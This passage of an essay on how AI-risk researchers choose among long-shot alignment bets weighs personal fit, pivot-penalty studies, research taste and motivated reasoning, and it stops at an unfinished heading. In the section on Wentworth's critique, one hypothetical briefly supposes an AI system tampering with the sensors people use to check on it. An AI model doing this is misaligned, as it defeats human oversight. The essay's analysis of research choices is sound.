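Still, at an error of 1.5, someone who really is three times as effective in their own field should ignore rival bets that look up to 36 times as valuable. From the outside, this person would look just like someone who stayed out of habit and had never compared the bets. If better evidence cut the error to 0.5, only the person maximising expected value would switch to a bet that looked four times as valuable. People's careers and published advice provide some chances to check for this difference.

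### What a change of field costs

Studies of scientists can help to answer whether f_B / f_A is usually nearer to 1 or to 10. In *The pivot penalty in research* (2025), Ryan Hill and colleagues compared the journals a new paper cited with those its authors had cited before, to measure how far the authors had moved from their earlier work. They did this for millions of papers and used a similar method for patents. The further people moved, the less impact their work had. Of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work, 7.4% were among the most-cited 5% in their field and year, compared with 2.2% of those furthest away. This penalty has grown over the past five decades.

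These figures come close to measuring fit, since each paper is compared with others in its own field. Papers closest to a researcher's earlier work were about 1.5 times as likely as a typical paper to reach the top group, and the most distant ones were 0.44 times as likely, a ratio of about 3.4. That ratio compares extremes, and partly compares different people. Researchers may also leave a field because they are doing badly in it, which would make moving look more harmful than it is. Hill and colleagues therefore looked at shocks that pushed people out of an area or pulled them into one, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, and still found substantial penalties for moving.

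In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer of an earlier version praised the data but thought the paper neglected the benefits of pivoting. The reviewer also raised the timing of rewards as another possible explanation. If a new field takes years to learn, early papers will understate what a newcomer eventually achieves there, and a pessimist who has decades could wait for the later results.

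Political pressure has forced some scientists to change topics. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) followed American scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues. As tensions rose, they had more trouble getting funding and tended to change topics. Those who did had less citation impact, but those who stayed closer to their old topics lost more funding. Some may have been right to change even though they were less effective afterwards, since work that nobody will fund has little general value.

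Part of the penalty seems to come from how other people receive a newcomer. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) looked at applicants to doctoral programmes, who have had little time to build expertise or a reputation they could lose. Those changing disciplines were still at a disadvantage in admissions. A recommendation letter from someone who published in the target discipline reduced that disadvantage by roughly three quarters, although this evidence is only suggestive.

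A theorist with a patient donor may not need their field's approval, but a reproductive biologist needs laboratories, collaborators and probably regulatory approval. A poor reception would therefore reduce what the biologist could achieve as well as how often others cited them.

The same research found no evidence that changing fields improves the odds of a rare, very large success. Students who had switched fields and enrolled were less likely to graduate and no more likely to achieve exceptional publication or citation impact. For a long-shot bet, the chance of exceptional success matters more than the average effect, because a pessimist would gladly accept ten wasted careers in exchange for one solution to alignment.

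Even so, 3.4 can't be taken as the personal fit of a mathematician who stays in agent theory. Citations go to work that an established community recognises, which may not be the work that would prevent a catastrophe. Agent theory and reprogenetics are also young fields with many newcomers, so an outsider may lose less by entering them than by entering an old discipline full of specialists.

### How much money it takes to move a scientist

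Scientists behave as though they would need a lot of money to change research direction. In *The Elasticity of Science*, the economist Myers (2020) studied competitions that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sometimes holds to fund research on a narrow topic. He looked at how similar each competition was to a scientist's earlier work, how much money it offered and whether the scientist entered. He then inferred how much money would compensate for a given change of direction.

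In his own summary, *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), he estimated that a scientist would expect about $4 million to accept a project 30% different from their earlier work, far more than the NIH awards under any of its common grants. The project's similarity to a scientist's earlier work mattered much more than money in decisions to apply. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

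Scientists may demand $4 million to change topics because they would achieve much less on the new one, or because they like their present work and fear for their careers, so the price is not a measure of fit. Only the lost achievement belongs in the expected-value calculation of someone who wants to prevent catastrophe. A scientist who would lose 10% of their effectiveness but refuses to move for less than millions is acting on some other motive.

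Myers also compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of NIH budgets. Those who won funding published more than those who didn't, and their work moved closer to the topic the NIH wanted. Both effects faded after four to five years. That might be long enough for proof tools due in 2027, but if a donor used a single grant to draw a biologist into reprogenetics, the biologist might leave the field long before the first children born with its help grew up.

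Targeted grants can still be worth the money, because Myers found that the scientists who pursued them may be productive enough to more than offset the extra cost of targeting. ARIA's offers to new formal-methods teams are large by NIH standards, but if software engineers respond to funding as biomedical scientists do, the offers will mostly attract teams that already do something close to verification.

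### When outsiders do better

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from InnoCentive, a company that posts research problems online and offers prizes for solving them. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) studied 166 problems from the laboratories of 26 firms. The firms' own scientists had already failed to solve most of them. 14,659 people downloaded at least one problem, 993 submitted a solution, and 59 won a prize. The firms did not know who had sent each solution.

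The researchers then surveyed the people who had submitted solutions and got 320 complete replies, 39 of them from winners. Respondents rated the problem from 1 (inside their field of expertise) to 7 (outside it), and those who rated it further outside their field were more likely to have won. Jeppesen and Lakhani reported a 3.3% increase in the odds of winning for each point, or roughly 21% across the whole scale. If they meant percentage points of probability, which is how researchers usually report such estimates, the effect would be far larger, since only about 12% of the respondents had won.

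The evidence is fairly weak in either case. The 3.3% figure was significant only at the 10% level, the loosest conventional threshold. When the researchers excluded people who had worked in teams, the underlying effect narrowly missed even that threshold. Respondents also judged their own distance from the problem, and winners already knew they had won when they answered. They may have liked to remember the problem as further from their own field than it was.

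Outsiders may also be especially suited to these problems. If a firm's chemists have tried the obvious chemistry for years, the remaining solutions are more likely to lie elsewhere. In one case that Jeppesen and Lakhani cite, a physicist used electromagnetism to solve what a firm had taken for a chemical engineering problem. Pessimists likewise think the obvious methods for alignment have failed or will fail, so an expert from a distant field might contribute more than another machine-learning researcher.

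But InnoCentive's winners still used their expertise, as the physicist used his knowledge of physics. Nearly three quarters of them based their solution wholly or partly on earlier work by themselves or others. People with fewer scientific interests did slightly better, which suggests that specialists had an advantage. Winners spent about 112 hours on the problem on average. These results support applying one's skills to an unfamiliar problem for a few weeks, which is a much smaller step than retraining as a geneticist.

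The prize problems also had clear criteria for success, and the firm could test and reject a solution with little effort. Formal methods come closest to this, because a computer can check whether a proof is valid. An outsider's claim to have found the right definition of agency would be much harder to assess, and nobody could test a plan to amplify intelligence until the children had grown up. When bad ideas are hard to reject, large numbers of proposed solutions from distant fields take more work to sort through, and the good ones are easier to miss.

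The two kinds of study are compatible. Hill and colleagues measured what usually happens to people who move, whereas a prize contest pays only for the best answer, even when hundreds of others fail. Someone choosing a career should give more weight to Hill and colleagues' findings, but a funder who can invite thousands of people to try, and can recognise a good answer, has more to learn from the contests.

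### Whether following one's training spreads effort well

A research community might benefit when people stay with their current approach, even if each of them would do slightly better to switch. The philosopher Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that a group of researchers who all chose the most promising approach could do worse than a group that split up. His historical example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous proofs that no force could move the continents, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on the theory. Kitcher thinks science was better off for their stubbornness.

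His model imagines chemists who want to learn the structure of an important molecule and have two methods to choose from. If n people use a method, its chance of success is:

p × (1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the chance of success with unlimited workers, and k is how quickly extra workers help. Each new worker adds less than the one before. If N people are available, only one of the methods can work, and the first has the better prospects, the best number to put on it is:

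n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

Some people should use the weaker method whenever ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN. The case for dividing people between the methods is therefore stronger when the community is large or the methods are almost equally promising.

Suppose there are 100 researchers, k is 0.02, and two long-shot bets have a 6% and a 2% chance of success at best. The formula puts 77 or 78 people on the stronger bet. The chance that one of the bets succeeds depends on the split as follows:

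| People on the stronger bet | People on the weaker bet | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 5.2% |
| 78 | 22 | 5.5% |
| 50 | 50 | 5.1% |
| 22 | 78 | 3.7% |

The gain from an ideal split is small here, and a bad split does more harm than having no split at all.

Training can divide a community without anyone planning it. Kitcher treats the workers in this model as interchangeable, but personal fit is easy to add. Suppose that training has divided the 100 researchers evenly between the two bets, and that anyone who switches becomes a third as effective. If everyone on the weaker bet moved to the stronger one, the chance of success would fall from 5.1% to 4.4%. No reshuffling would improve on the 5.1% the group achieves when everyone follows their training, because the stronger bet is three times as promising and the loss of effectiveness from switching exactly cancels that advantage.

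That result depends on starting from an even split. Universities rarely train people with the needs of alignment in mind. If training had put 78 people on the weaker bet, 42 of them should move despite losing two thirds of their effectiveness, which would raise the chance of success from 3.7% to 4.1%.

The defence fails most badly when nobody has trained for the best bet. With all 100 people on the weaker bet, the chance of success is 1.7%. If 75 of them retrained and worked at a third of their old effectiveness, it would be 3.1%. The break-even rule still works here, provided that V reflects how many people already work on each bet. For the first person to move, the empty bet is worth about 22 times as much as the crowded one, with a factor of three due to its better prospects and a factor of about seven due to the crowding.

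Noisy estimates weaken this conclusion but do not overturn it. The factor of three is a guess about which bet is better, and at an error of 1.5 it should shrink to about 1.4. The factor of seven needs much less shrinking, because anyone can count how many people work on a bet. The empty bet would still look about ten times as valuable to the first person who considered moving, enough to outweigh a threefold loss of fit.

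Reprogenetics may be a real case of this kind. Most people in AI safety come from mathematics and computer science, the fields that agent theory and formal methods draw on. Embryologists and geneticists know much more about making healthy cells, but most have no interest in alignment. If amplification is the best bet, pessimists who all chose work that fit their training would leave it badly understaffed.

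Kitcher also considers methods that achieve little until they reach a critical mass of workers. He finds that everyone should join the better method if the whole community could do so before extra workers stopped helping. If a handful of pessimists split up across four bets, each bet might have too few people to achieve anything.

His model also assumes that everyone can tell a correct answer from an incorrect one, and that a failed attempt with one method doesn't harm the other. Both assumptions could be wrong for these bets. For example, a company might believe a mistaken theory of agency and so build something dangerous before the other bets had succeeded.

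The desire for credit can also spread effort across theories. *Research Motivations and “The Division of Cognitive Labor”*, a forum post on Kitcher's paper, describes his argument that scientists who want credit will divide themselves better than scientists who want only the truth, because pioneers in a neglected area win more recognition. The post objects that a truth-seeker would want to explore both theories, rather than commit to one, if the lead were only 51 to 49. The review article *Diversity and the division of cognitive labor* traces many of the benefits in models like Kitcher's to differences among the researchers. Training is a plausible source of such differences, but people who learned about AI risk in the same places may have less varied training than one would expect from the size of the group.

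Viola (2015) argues in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* that a good division of effort depends on institutions as well as an invisible hand. For long-shot bets, institutions might help most by paying for retraining. But Myers wrote in 2019 that he knew of no grant intended simply to let scientists change the focus of their laboratory. A mathematician who wanted to learn embryology for the sake of alignment would probably need savings, or a donor who already believed in the bet.

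## The view that research taste should guide the choice

An expected-value calculation needs numbers, and in a young field these may be little more than guesses. Many researchers instead choose their work by research taste, a trained judgement about which problems and approaches will produce useful results, and they can only partly explain their reasons. If pessimists trust taste more than estimates, two of them with the same training and the same forecasts could still choose different bets, because one finds agent theory promising and the other does not.

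### How researchers acquire taste

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher and co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes taste from technique in the interview *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad*. He describes taste as the ability to pick good problems and good ways to attack them, and technique as skill in carrying out the work, such as a chemist's handling of pipettes. He thinks taste is probably harder to develop.

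In *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), Olah explains that research taste is slow to develop because finding out whether an idea was good often takes months. A researcher therefore gets only a few results a year to learn from. His exercises add quicker but less reliable signals. A student can list research ideas, ask a mentor to rate each from 1 to 10, and discuss the ones they disagree about. A researcher with too many ideas to try can watch what happens when somebody else tries one.

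Taste also covers smaller decisions, such as which odd result to follow up or which experiment would distinguish between two explanations. A researcher may learn within days whether an experiment was well designed, but can wait years to learn whether the project was worth starting. Taste in smaller decisions therefore develops faster, and people often become confident about which projects to choose before their judgment is accurate.

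Olah warns that collaborators and advisers strongly influence a researcher's taste, and he suggests finding neighbouring schools of thought that disagree and stating the best version of their view. Many pessimists learned about alignment from the same few people, so when they find the same approach promising, they may be repeating one judgement rather than confirming it independently.

Relying on taste is most appealing in fields with no settled method. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025), Benson-Tilsen draws on about a decade of trying to solve alignment. He tells newcomers that nobody has a list of the important problems, and that they will have to work out the questions as well as the answers. An explicit estimate requires a series of steps that can be assigned probabilities. When nobody can state the steps, an experienced researcher's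 feeling that an approach is going nowhere may be more informative than a precise figure.

Benson-Tilsen recommends a game in which people propose a complete design for safe AGI and then try to break it. He thinks newcomers should play it five or ten times as much as they otherwise would. The game gives quick feedback, because players can find a fatal flaw in an afternoon. But nobody has a working design to learn from, so players could become very good at spotting flaws without learning to recognise a good proposal.

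### How people find footholds

Wentworth's explanation of how people get started on hard problems would account for much of the disagreement among pessimists. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), where he accuses the field of working on what is easy, he wrote that physicists who understand the hard parts of alignment tend to see footholds at once, where most people see a blank wall. He explained in the comments that he had physicists in mind mostly because they know so much applied mathematics. He wrote that people usually find a foothold by noticing that part of the problem resembles something they know and borrowing the tools that work there.

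Kosoy's research fits this description, since she borrowed the regret bound from the theory of machine learning. A neuroscientist might notice that a scanned brain would already have human motives, so nobody would need to define them. A geneticist who heard that nobody alive is clever enough to solve alignment would naturally think of trying to produce cleverer people. Each of the three has found a real research opportunity that the other two could not easily have found.

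A foothold is meant to be more than good personal fit. It is supposed to be evidence that the bet can work, which people without the right background lack. The strength of that evidence depends on how often experts see footholds that lead nowhere. If a bet has a prior chance p of working, and an expert sees a foothold with probability a when it would work and b when it would not, then:

P(works | foothold) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

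Suppose that an approach has a 2% chance of success (p) and that experts see footholds in 90% of the approaches that would succeed (a). Seeing a foothold raises the chance of success to 17% if experts see them in 9% of the approaches that would fail, but only to 3% if they see them in 60%. People who have mastered a set of tools tend to see uses for them in many places, so 3% is probably nearer the truth.

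Wentworth gives little evidence that physicists' footholds lead to progress. He says that many people at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, were making progress, but he is judging that by his own taste. A later review described most of the essay as a complaint, by someone who likes physics-style approaches, that the average alignment researcher has different taste. The review is unkind, but a geneticist could write much the same essay about geneticists, and Wentworth offers no independent test that would support his version over the geneticist's.

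Benson-Tilsen is an awkward case for the argument because he left the problem he had spent years building tools for. He compares solving alignment to reaching the Moon starting with ancient Greek technology. In this comparison, most agent theory is like "mathematicians screwing around", which is healthy research that would eventually lead to calculus but would take a very long time.

His low opinion of agent theory comes from long familiarity with it. He has spent less time on reprogenetics, and people who know one field's difficulties well can underestimate another's. When a reader suggested that he debate an agent theorist, he was willing but said that his belief in some better kind of theory was "basically just a guess about methodology" and would be hard to argue about. When two people's tastes in methodology differ like this, waiting may be the only way to settle the disagreement.

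### Whether curiosity predicts breakthroughs

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, defends a different way of following taste. In the discussion under his post *Defining alignment research*, he argued that intrinsic interest in a topic seems to be one of the best predictors of the most important breakthroughs, citing Darwin and Newton. The post itself notes that Darwin's study of barnacles and finches led him to principles that govern all life. Someone looking for those principles would have had no obvious reason to start with barnacles.

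Ngo's modern example is Olah, who he thinks has done more than almost anyone to benefit alignment. He suspects that Olah's interest in how neural networks work is unusually strong relative to his concern about alignment, and that this helps explain his success. Ngo would rather an interpretability team hire someone who is fascinated by neural networks and seldom thinks about alignment than someone who cares deeply about AI going well but finds neural networks dull.

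One commenter replied that they would hire the person who cares. They cited Sam Marks, whose interpretability research they thought had achieved more than most because he tries to make it useful, though they added that it builds on work by people without that aim. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called Olah's work "approximately irrelevant to alignment" and said that Olah's motivation explained this. Because the two sides disagree about how much Olah's work achieved, Ngo's example of him cannot settle whether curiosity works. Habryka later said that he was relying on his own detailed model of the alignment problem, which is what the two sides disagree about.

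A simpler weakness of the historical examples is survivorship bias. Darwin and Newton are famous because they succeeded, and nobody has counted the equally fascinated people who discovered nothing. The AI researcher Christian Szegedy made a similar claim, that most of his best work came from ideas that everybody at first called useless or uninteresting. Olah saw a lot of truth in this but warned of the same bias.

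A breakthrough also has to be relevant to alignment. Suppose a fascinated researcher has a 4% chance of a breakthrough, and one in ten such breakthroughs would help with alignment. Suppose another researcher, who chooses topics for their usefulness, has a 2% chance of a breakthrough, and three in ten would help. The first has a 0.4% chance of helping and the second 0.6%. Following curiosity is the better bet only if it raises the chance of a breakthrough by a larger factor than it lowers the chance that the breakthrough helps. Ngo accepts that people motivated by alignment have tended to choose more valuable directions. He thinks funders could get most of that benefit by favouring research that is principled, robust and general, whatever its motive.

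Ngo's argument is more useful for deciding who should work on a bet than for choosing one, because all four bets have people who love their subject. Many of those who love brain mapping have never worried about alignment, so a pessimist who believes in both emulation and the value of curiosity might do better to fund them than to join them. Olah's advice not to force oneself into unexciting work is also sound, because boredom lowers personal fit. But the bet a researcher finds exciting may not be the one most likely to prevent a catastrophe.

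### When trained intuition is reliable

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when professional intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Klein had studied experts who use it well, such as commanders of firefighting crews. They expected to disagree but arrived at the same two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain cues that predict what will happen, and the expert must have had long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

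Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, although they could not at first say how. Researchers later worked out which signs the nurses were using, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. A scientist who cannot fully explain a preference for one approach may likewise be responding to real evidence.

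Long-range political forecasting meets neither condition. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that highly educated specialists predicted distant events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this more to the environment than to the specialists, because large historical developments may be too complex for anyone to forecast.

The forecasters could not have detected the problem by introspection, because unskilled intuitions feel much like skilled ones. Expertise also varies by task, so an auditor may judge unpaid invoices well and signs of fraud badly. Kahneman was especially interested in professionals who gain confidence from good feedback on short-term tasks and then bring it to long-term judgements, where feedback is late, sparse and ambiguous. A theorist with an excellent record of guessing which lemmas are true could easily make the same mistake when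 judging which theory will prevent extinction.

### Small decisions and large ones

All four bets involve some decisions that could train reliable taste and others that could not. The times in this table are rough guesses:

| Bet | A small decision | Feedback on it | A large judgement | Feedback on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal methods | Which lemma to prove next | A proof checker's verdict, often within hours | Whether developers of dangerous AI will adopt proofs | Years |
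| Agent theory | Which theorem to attempt | A proof or counterexample, in days to months | Whether the definitions fit powerful AI systems | Perhaps only once such systems exist |
| Amplification | Which treatment to try on a cell | Laboratory results, in weeks to months | Whether the children will solve alignment | Two decades or more |
| Brain emulation | Which model of a neuron to use | Comparison with recordings, in days to months | Whether an emulation keeps the original's values | No agreed test |

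Formal methods come closest to meeting the two conditions. A proof checker gives a clear answer quickly, and because ARIA pays a partner to attack the verified systems, its teams also learn whether they proved the right thing. An engineer could develop excellent judgement this way about which software is worth verifying, but the work would not teach them whether rival governments will agree to use it.

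Agent theorists get equally clear feedback on their proofs, and Kahneman and Klein cite a review that lists mathematicians among the professions with real expertise. Their definitions are harder to check. If no AI system can yet be used to test a definition of agency, theorists get their quickest feedback from other theorists, who probably share their taste. *Two rules for good research taste* warns against being drawn to methods with attractive equations, and a small community that admires the same equations will not correct that error.

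Quick feedback can do harm if it is misleading. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often had a feeling that certain patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands, which infected them and made his predictions come true. Biologists and neuroscientists face a milder risk when they use an easily measured result as a substitute for the one they want. The plausible behaviour of Eon's fly is one example, and a treated cell that looks healthy in a dish but cannot develop into a healthy child would be another.

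Choosing between bets is much further from meeting the conditions. A researcher who finishes three projects a year for twenty years finds out 60 times whether they chose a good project, which is few compared with the 50,000 to 100,000 patterns that chess masters are thought to recognise. The same person might see one or two long-shot bets run their course. Nobody has seen one prevent an AI catastrophe, and if no catastrophe came, people would still argue about which bet deserved the credit. Failures are easier to observe. People who watched MIRI lose confidence in its theory team learned something about how slowly such work can go, but one case is not enough to train an intuition.

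Olah recommends reading the history of science for more cases, but people with almost any research taste can find precedents in it. Engineers built steam engines before anyone had a theory of thermodynamics, which should encourage people who prefer to build first, but physicists understood fission before anyone built a reactor.

Explicit calculation would not necessarily do better than research taste. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies comparing experts, mostly in medicine and psychology, with simple statistical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies, the experts did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. Rules do well when cues are weak because they apply the cues consistently. But building a rule requires the right variables, a measurable outcome and a set of similar cases, which long-shot bets lack. An expected-value estimate for a bet also relies on judgements,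 though it has the advantage of letting other people see which judgement they dispute.

Consistency might help more with choices within a bet than with choices between bets. In one experiment, 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality tests, and a researcher fitted a formula to each clinician's past diagnoses. When applied to new patients, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. Someone who had rated two hundred research ideas for Olah's exercise could fit a formula to their own taste in the same way, but there are too few long-shot bets to do this for choices between them.

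A pessimist comparing bets can still use specialists' taste to judge the individual steps each bet depends on. If an experienced embryologist doubts that a particular way of resetting a cell will work, her doubt should lower the estimate for amplification, even if she cannot fully explain it. But her feeling that amplification will save the world and agent theory won't deserves no more weight than that of any other well-informed person.

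## The view that the choice is rationalised afterwards

A more sceptical view is that a pessimist's skills, sense of identity, colleagues and funding determine which bet they back, and that they work out the expected-value case for it afterwards. For example, a mathematician might join a group of theorists, enjoy the work, make friends there and win a grant. When someone later asks why agent theory is the best use of a career, the mathematician gives forecasts and probabilities that support it, and sincerely believes them.

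Rationalising a choice differs from following one's expertise. A mathematician who relies on personal fit can admit that brain emulation has more general value and still have good reason to stay in agent theory. One who rationalises overrates the general value of agent theory because that makes staying feel right. To tell them apart, one would have to know whether each would have switched if an honest estimate had clearly favoured another bet, or would have come up with a different estimate to justify staying.

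Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which is reasoning steered towards a conclusion someone wants for reasons other than its truth. People are mostly unaware of doing it, and it is not lying. One explanation is that brains learn from reward which lines of thought to pursue. If a thought could lead someone to admit that five years of their work were wasted, it feels unpleasant from the start, so they turn to something else before examining it.

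Long-shot bets are easy to rationalise. When extinction is at stake, almost any programme looks worthwhile if its backer asks only whether it might help. A one-in-a-million chance of saving eight billion people is worth 8,000 lives in expectation. That looks excellent in isolation, but another programme of the same cost might have a one-in-a-thousand chance. Choosing by expected value requires comparing the two, which a backer who already likes the first programme has little wish to do.

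### How a preference gets into an estimate

A preference can first affect what people read. Hart and colleagues (2009) pooled experiments in which people chose material, usually from a list of titles. The odds of choosing something that agreed with their views were nearly twice the odds of choosing something that disagreed. A pessimist comparing bets has more freedom to be selective, because nobody gives them a balanced list and they do much of the search from memory.

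People also apply uneven standards of proof. Dawson and colleagues (2002) asked people to test a rule by turning over cards. The right method is to turn over the cards that could break the rule, but most people look for cards that fit it. Only about 15% normally used the right method, but about 50% did when the rule implied that they themselves might die early. Many people evidently could test a claim properly but did so mainly when they wanted it to be false.

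Knowing a subject well does not seem to protect people from rationalising. Taber and Lodge (2006) asked people to judge political arguments and told them to set their feelings aside. The participants with the strongest views and the most knowledge spent 25–50% longer on arguments they disagreed with, and used most of the extra time to think of objections. An earlier finding that skill with numbers makes such bias worse has not held up, but neither intelligence nor expertise usually reduces it.

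Another mechanism is that backers stop estimating once they like the answer. They check a disappointing first estimate for mistakes but accept a pleasing one, so the result is slanted even if every correction is sound. If there are three reasonable ways to make an estimate, and each has a 30% chance of favouring the bet by luck, a backer who stops at the first favourable answer will get one 66% of the time. Months later, the backer will probably remember that answer better than the earlier attempts.

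Bias is hardest to notice when it is spread across many small choices. In the 1990s, a consultant wrote a cost-effectiveness study for a startup with a new medical device. The company paid well and provided pleasant trips but never pressed for a particular result, and the consultant believed at the time that the study was objective. About a decade later, the consultant reread the published article and found that nearly every choice of method and every estimate leaned slightly towards the device. Peer reviewers had missed this because each estimate was reasonable on its own.

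Estimates for long-shot bets are especially vulnerable because they multiply several uncertain quantities together. The following table shows a hypothetical estimate for one new research team, first with even-handed guesses and then with every guess raised by 30%:

| Input | Even-handed guess | Raised by 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the science works | 20% | 26% |
| Chance that it is ready in time | 40% | 52% |
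| Chance that the main developers adopt it | 30% | 39% |
| Fall in the probability of catastrophe if they do | 30 points | 39 points |
| Share of the result due to the new team | 5% | 6.5% |
| **Value of the team's work** | **0.036 points** | **0.134 points** |

Saying 26% instead of 20% overstates a probability by a factor of 1.3, which is too small an error for colleagues to call dishonest. But if a team overstates each of five inputs by that factor and multiplies them together, its work looks about 3.7 times as valuable, because 1.3⁵ ≈ 3.7. If each input were equally likely to be too low or too high by that factor, the errors would partly cancel, and the product would typically be wrong by a factor of about 1.8 in either direction.

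A backer may also underrate a rival bet, for example by dividing each of its five inputs by 1.3. The two biases together then favour the backer's own bet by a factor of 3.7 × 3.7, or about 14. Two pessimists whose bets were equally good could each conclude that their own was 14 times better. Consulting more of their colleagues would not help if those colleagues shared their preference, since averaging removes only errors that point in different directions.

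### Why it is hard to prove

Slanted estimates do not show that any particular person was biased. Little (2025) proved that when researchers cannot directly observe people's motives or earlier beliefs, anything that looks like motivated reasoning could equally come from an unbiased person who started with different beliefs. A neuroscientist and a mathematician might read the same arguments about emulation and disagree more afterwards because they started with different views of how hard it is to model a neuron.

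Celniker and Ditto (2024) avoided this problem by measuring people's earlier beliefs as well as their preferences. People rated a study's methods much lower when the results were unwelcome than when they did not know the results, and their preferences affected the ratings independently of their earlier beliefs. This supports the view that motivated reasoning is real and common, but nobody has run such an experiment on the backers of long-shot bets.

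Without an experiment, an outsider can check whether the errors tend to go in one direction. If backers were making honest mistakes, careful checks would raise their estimates about as often as they lowered them. A few published examples come from effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and whose donors have paid for much AI safety research. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, had credited its advice with several important changes of career. When a senior analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy questioned some of the people involved in more detail, some of them gave the charity significantly less credit than it had claimed.

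ALLFED, a charity that works on feeding people after global disasters, published an estimate of its own cost-effectiveness. An outside reviewer's estimate was noticeably lower, though still large. The reviewer thought ALLFED was unusual for its openness rather than its errors. This matters when comparing bets, because outsiders can't tell whether a backer has skewed an estimate that was never published.

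Even a run of downward corrections has an innocent explanation. People tend to join the bets they rate highly, and high ratings are more likely to be overestimates. If 100 people judge a bet without bias, each typically wrong by a factor of about three, and the five most impressed go to work on it, the estimates of those five will be around ten times too high on average. They will also write most of the public arguments for the bet, while the other 95 work on something else and seldom mention it.

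A backer who was merely lucky should become somewhat less confident when new evidence counts against the bet, whereas a motivated one will tend to find new reasons for the same conclusion. This test works well when evidence arrives quickly, but for a bet on children who have not been born, it could take decades.

### Whether pessimists are looking under the streetlight

Wentworth applies a similar criticism to mainstream alignment research in *The Field of AI Alignment*. He compares the researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in a park but searches for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth thinks most of the field has drifted towards problems that are easy to work on, whether or not humanity needs to solve them to survive.

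Part of his explanation requires no self-deception. He imagines two new researchers. Alice tries to get AI systems to reveal what they know even when people cannot check it. After a few months she understands why this is hard, sees that she has made no progress and moves into governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. He gets small but visible results, so he keeps going and his funders keep paying him. Nobody can easily measure whether Bob's work makes human survival more likely, but his progress is easy to see, so over time the field fills up with people like him.

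Wentworth thinks AI companies choose among safety theories in the same way. In his example, the head of a company wants to win the race to AGI but also needs a safety strategy. One adviser thinks racing is incompatible with safety. Another has a theory that, read generously, might allow racing. The company adopts the second theory, and its staff end up with a version more favourable to racing than the adviser's own.

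The other part of Wentworth's explanation is closer to motivated reasoning. Carol, also imaginary, works on the same problem as Alice and realises that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She briefly wonders how to manage without trustworthy sensors, cannot see where to start, and goes back to something easier. She justifies this afterwards, perhaps by saying that the full problem is impossible without a simplifying assumption, that an easier version is still useful progress, or that near-term AI systems will solve the rest. If someone argues her out of one reason, she will find another. Most often, Wentworth thinks, she never asks whether the easier work helps, because her friends treat it as useful.

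This argument also applies to long shots. Backers of amplification and emulation want to hand the hardest problem to more capable minds, much as Carol hopes that near-term AI will solve it. Their case is stronger than hers because a clever child or an emulated scientist would start with human motives. But someone who had found alignment theory miserable would also have a motive to believe that nobody alive could do it.

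Wentworth's own work is open to the same suspicion. When someone finds a foothold because a problem suits their tools, a critic may see little difference from choosing the problem because it is easy. Wentworth would answer that his footholds are on the core problem, but this assumes that he has identified the core problem correctly. One researcher who replied to the essay pointed out that theorists' lists of the hard problems all differ, and guessed that persisting with a wrong problem or a doomed approach had done about as much damage as chasing easy problems.

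Another reply parodied the story about the company head, with a physicist called John as the main character. John turns to alignment and perhaps needs a critique of the field to hide his own programme's lack of contact with evidence. The parody is unfair to Wentworth, who has proved theorems that others can check, but it does identify a real difference, which is that a theorist may stay in the work because no result ever shows that the theory has failed, whereas Bob stays because he keeps getting results.

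Wentworth has suggested asking whether a piece of work is general enough to remain relevant once people have solved the rest of the problem. A theorem about concepts does better on this test than a safety filter tuned to one chatbot. But a theorem can be general without helping anyone control an AI system, so generality alone does not show that someone is working on the right problem.

### Motives that favour the mainstream

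Money and prestige mostly draw people away from long shots. A pessimist who is good at machine learning could usually earn far more at an AI company than at a small non-profit, and would have more colleagues and an easier time explaining the job. If Wentworth is right about funders, they are also likely to stop funding people who work on hard problems without producing results. One person who replied to his essay described several attempts at the hard version of the problem, each of which lasted months without funding and ended in burnout.

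Rationalisation poorly explains why pessimists leave mainstream alignment, since someone who mainly wanted a comfortable career would have found reasons to believe in it. It better explains which long shot they choose next. A mathematician who has given up on present methods can move into agent theory and keep most of their skills, friends and reputation, but would lose nearly all of them by moving into embryology.

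Long shots also offer personal rewards. Someone in a group of twenty can get more recognition than someone in a company of thousands, and some people like to think of themselves as farsighted or brave enough to face the possibility of doom. If a bet's backers have always said it would probably fail, its failure will not embarrass them much.

Despair can also encourage wishful thinking. According to a researcher MIRI had once supported, after the institute's leaders lost hope it was natural for others to think that if MIRI was right, everyone was doomed anyway, so they might as well assume it was wrong. This is partly reasonable as a way of planning, because effort matters only in cases where it can change the outcome. But it is no reason to think those cases are more likely, and a backer who moves from planning for a hopeful case to expecting it will overrate the bet.

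### What grant reviewers know and whom they favour

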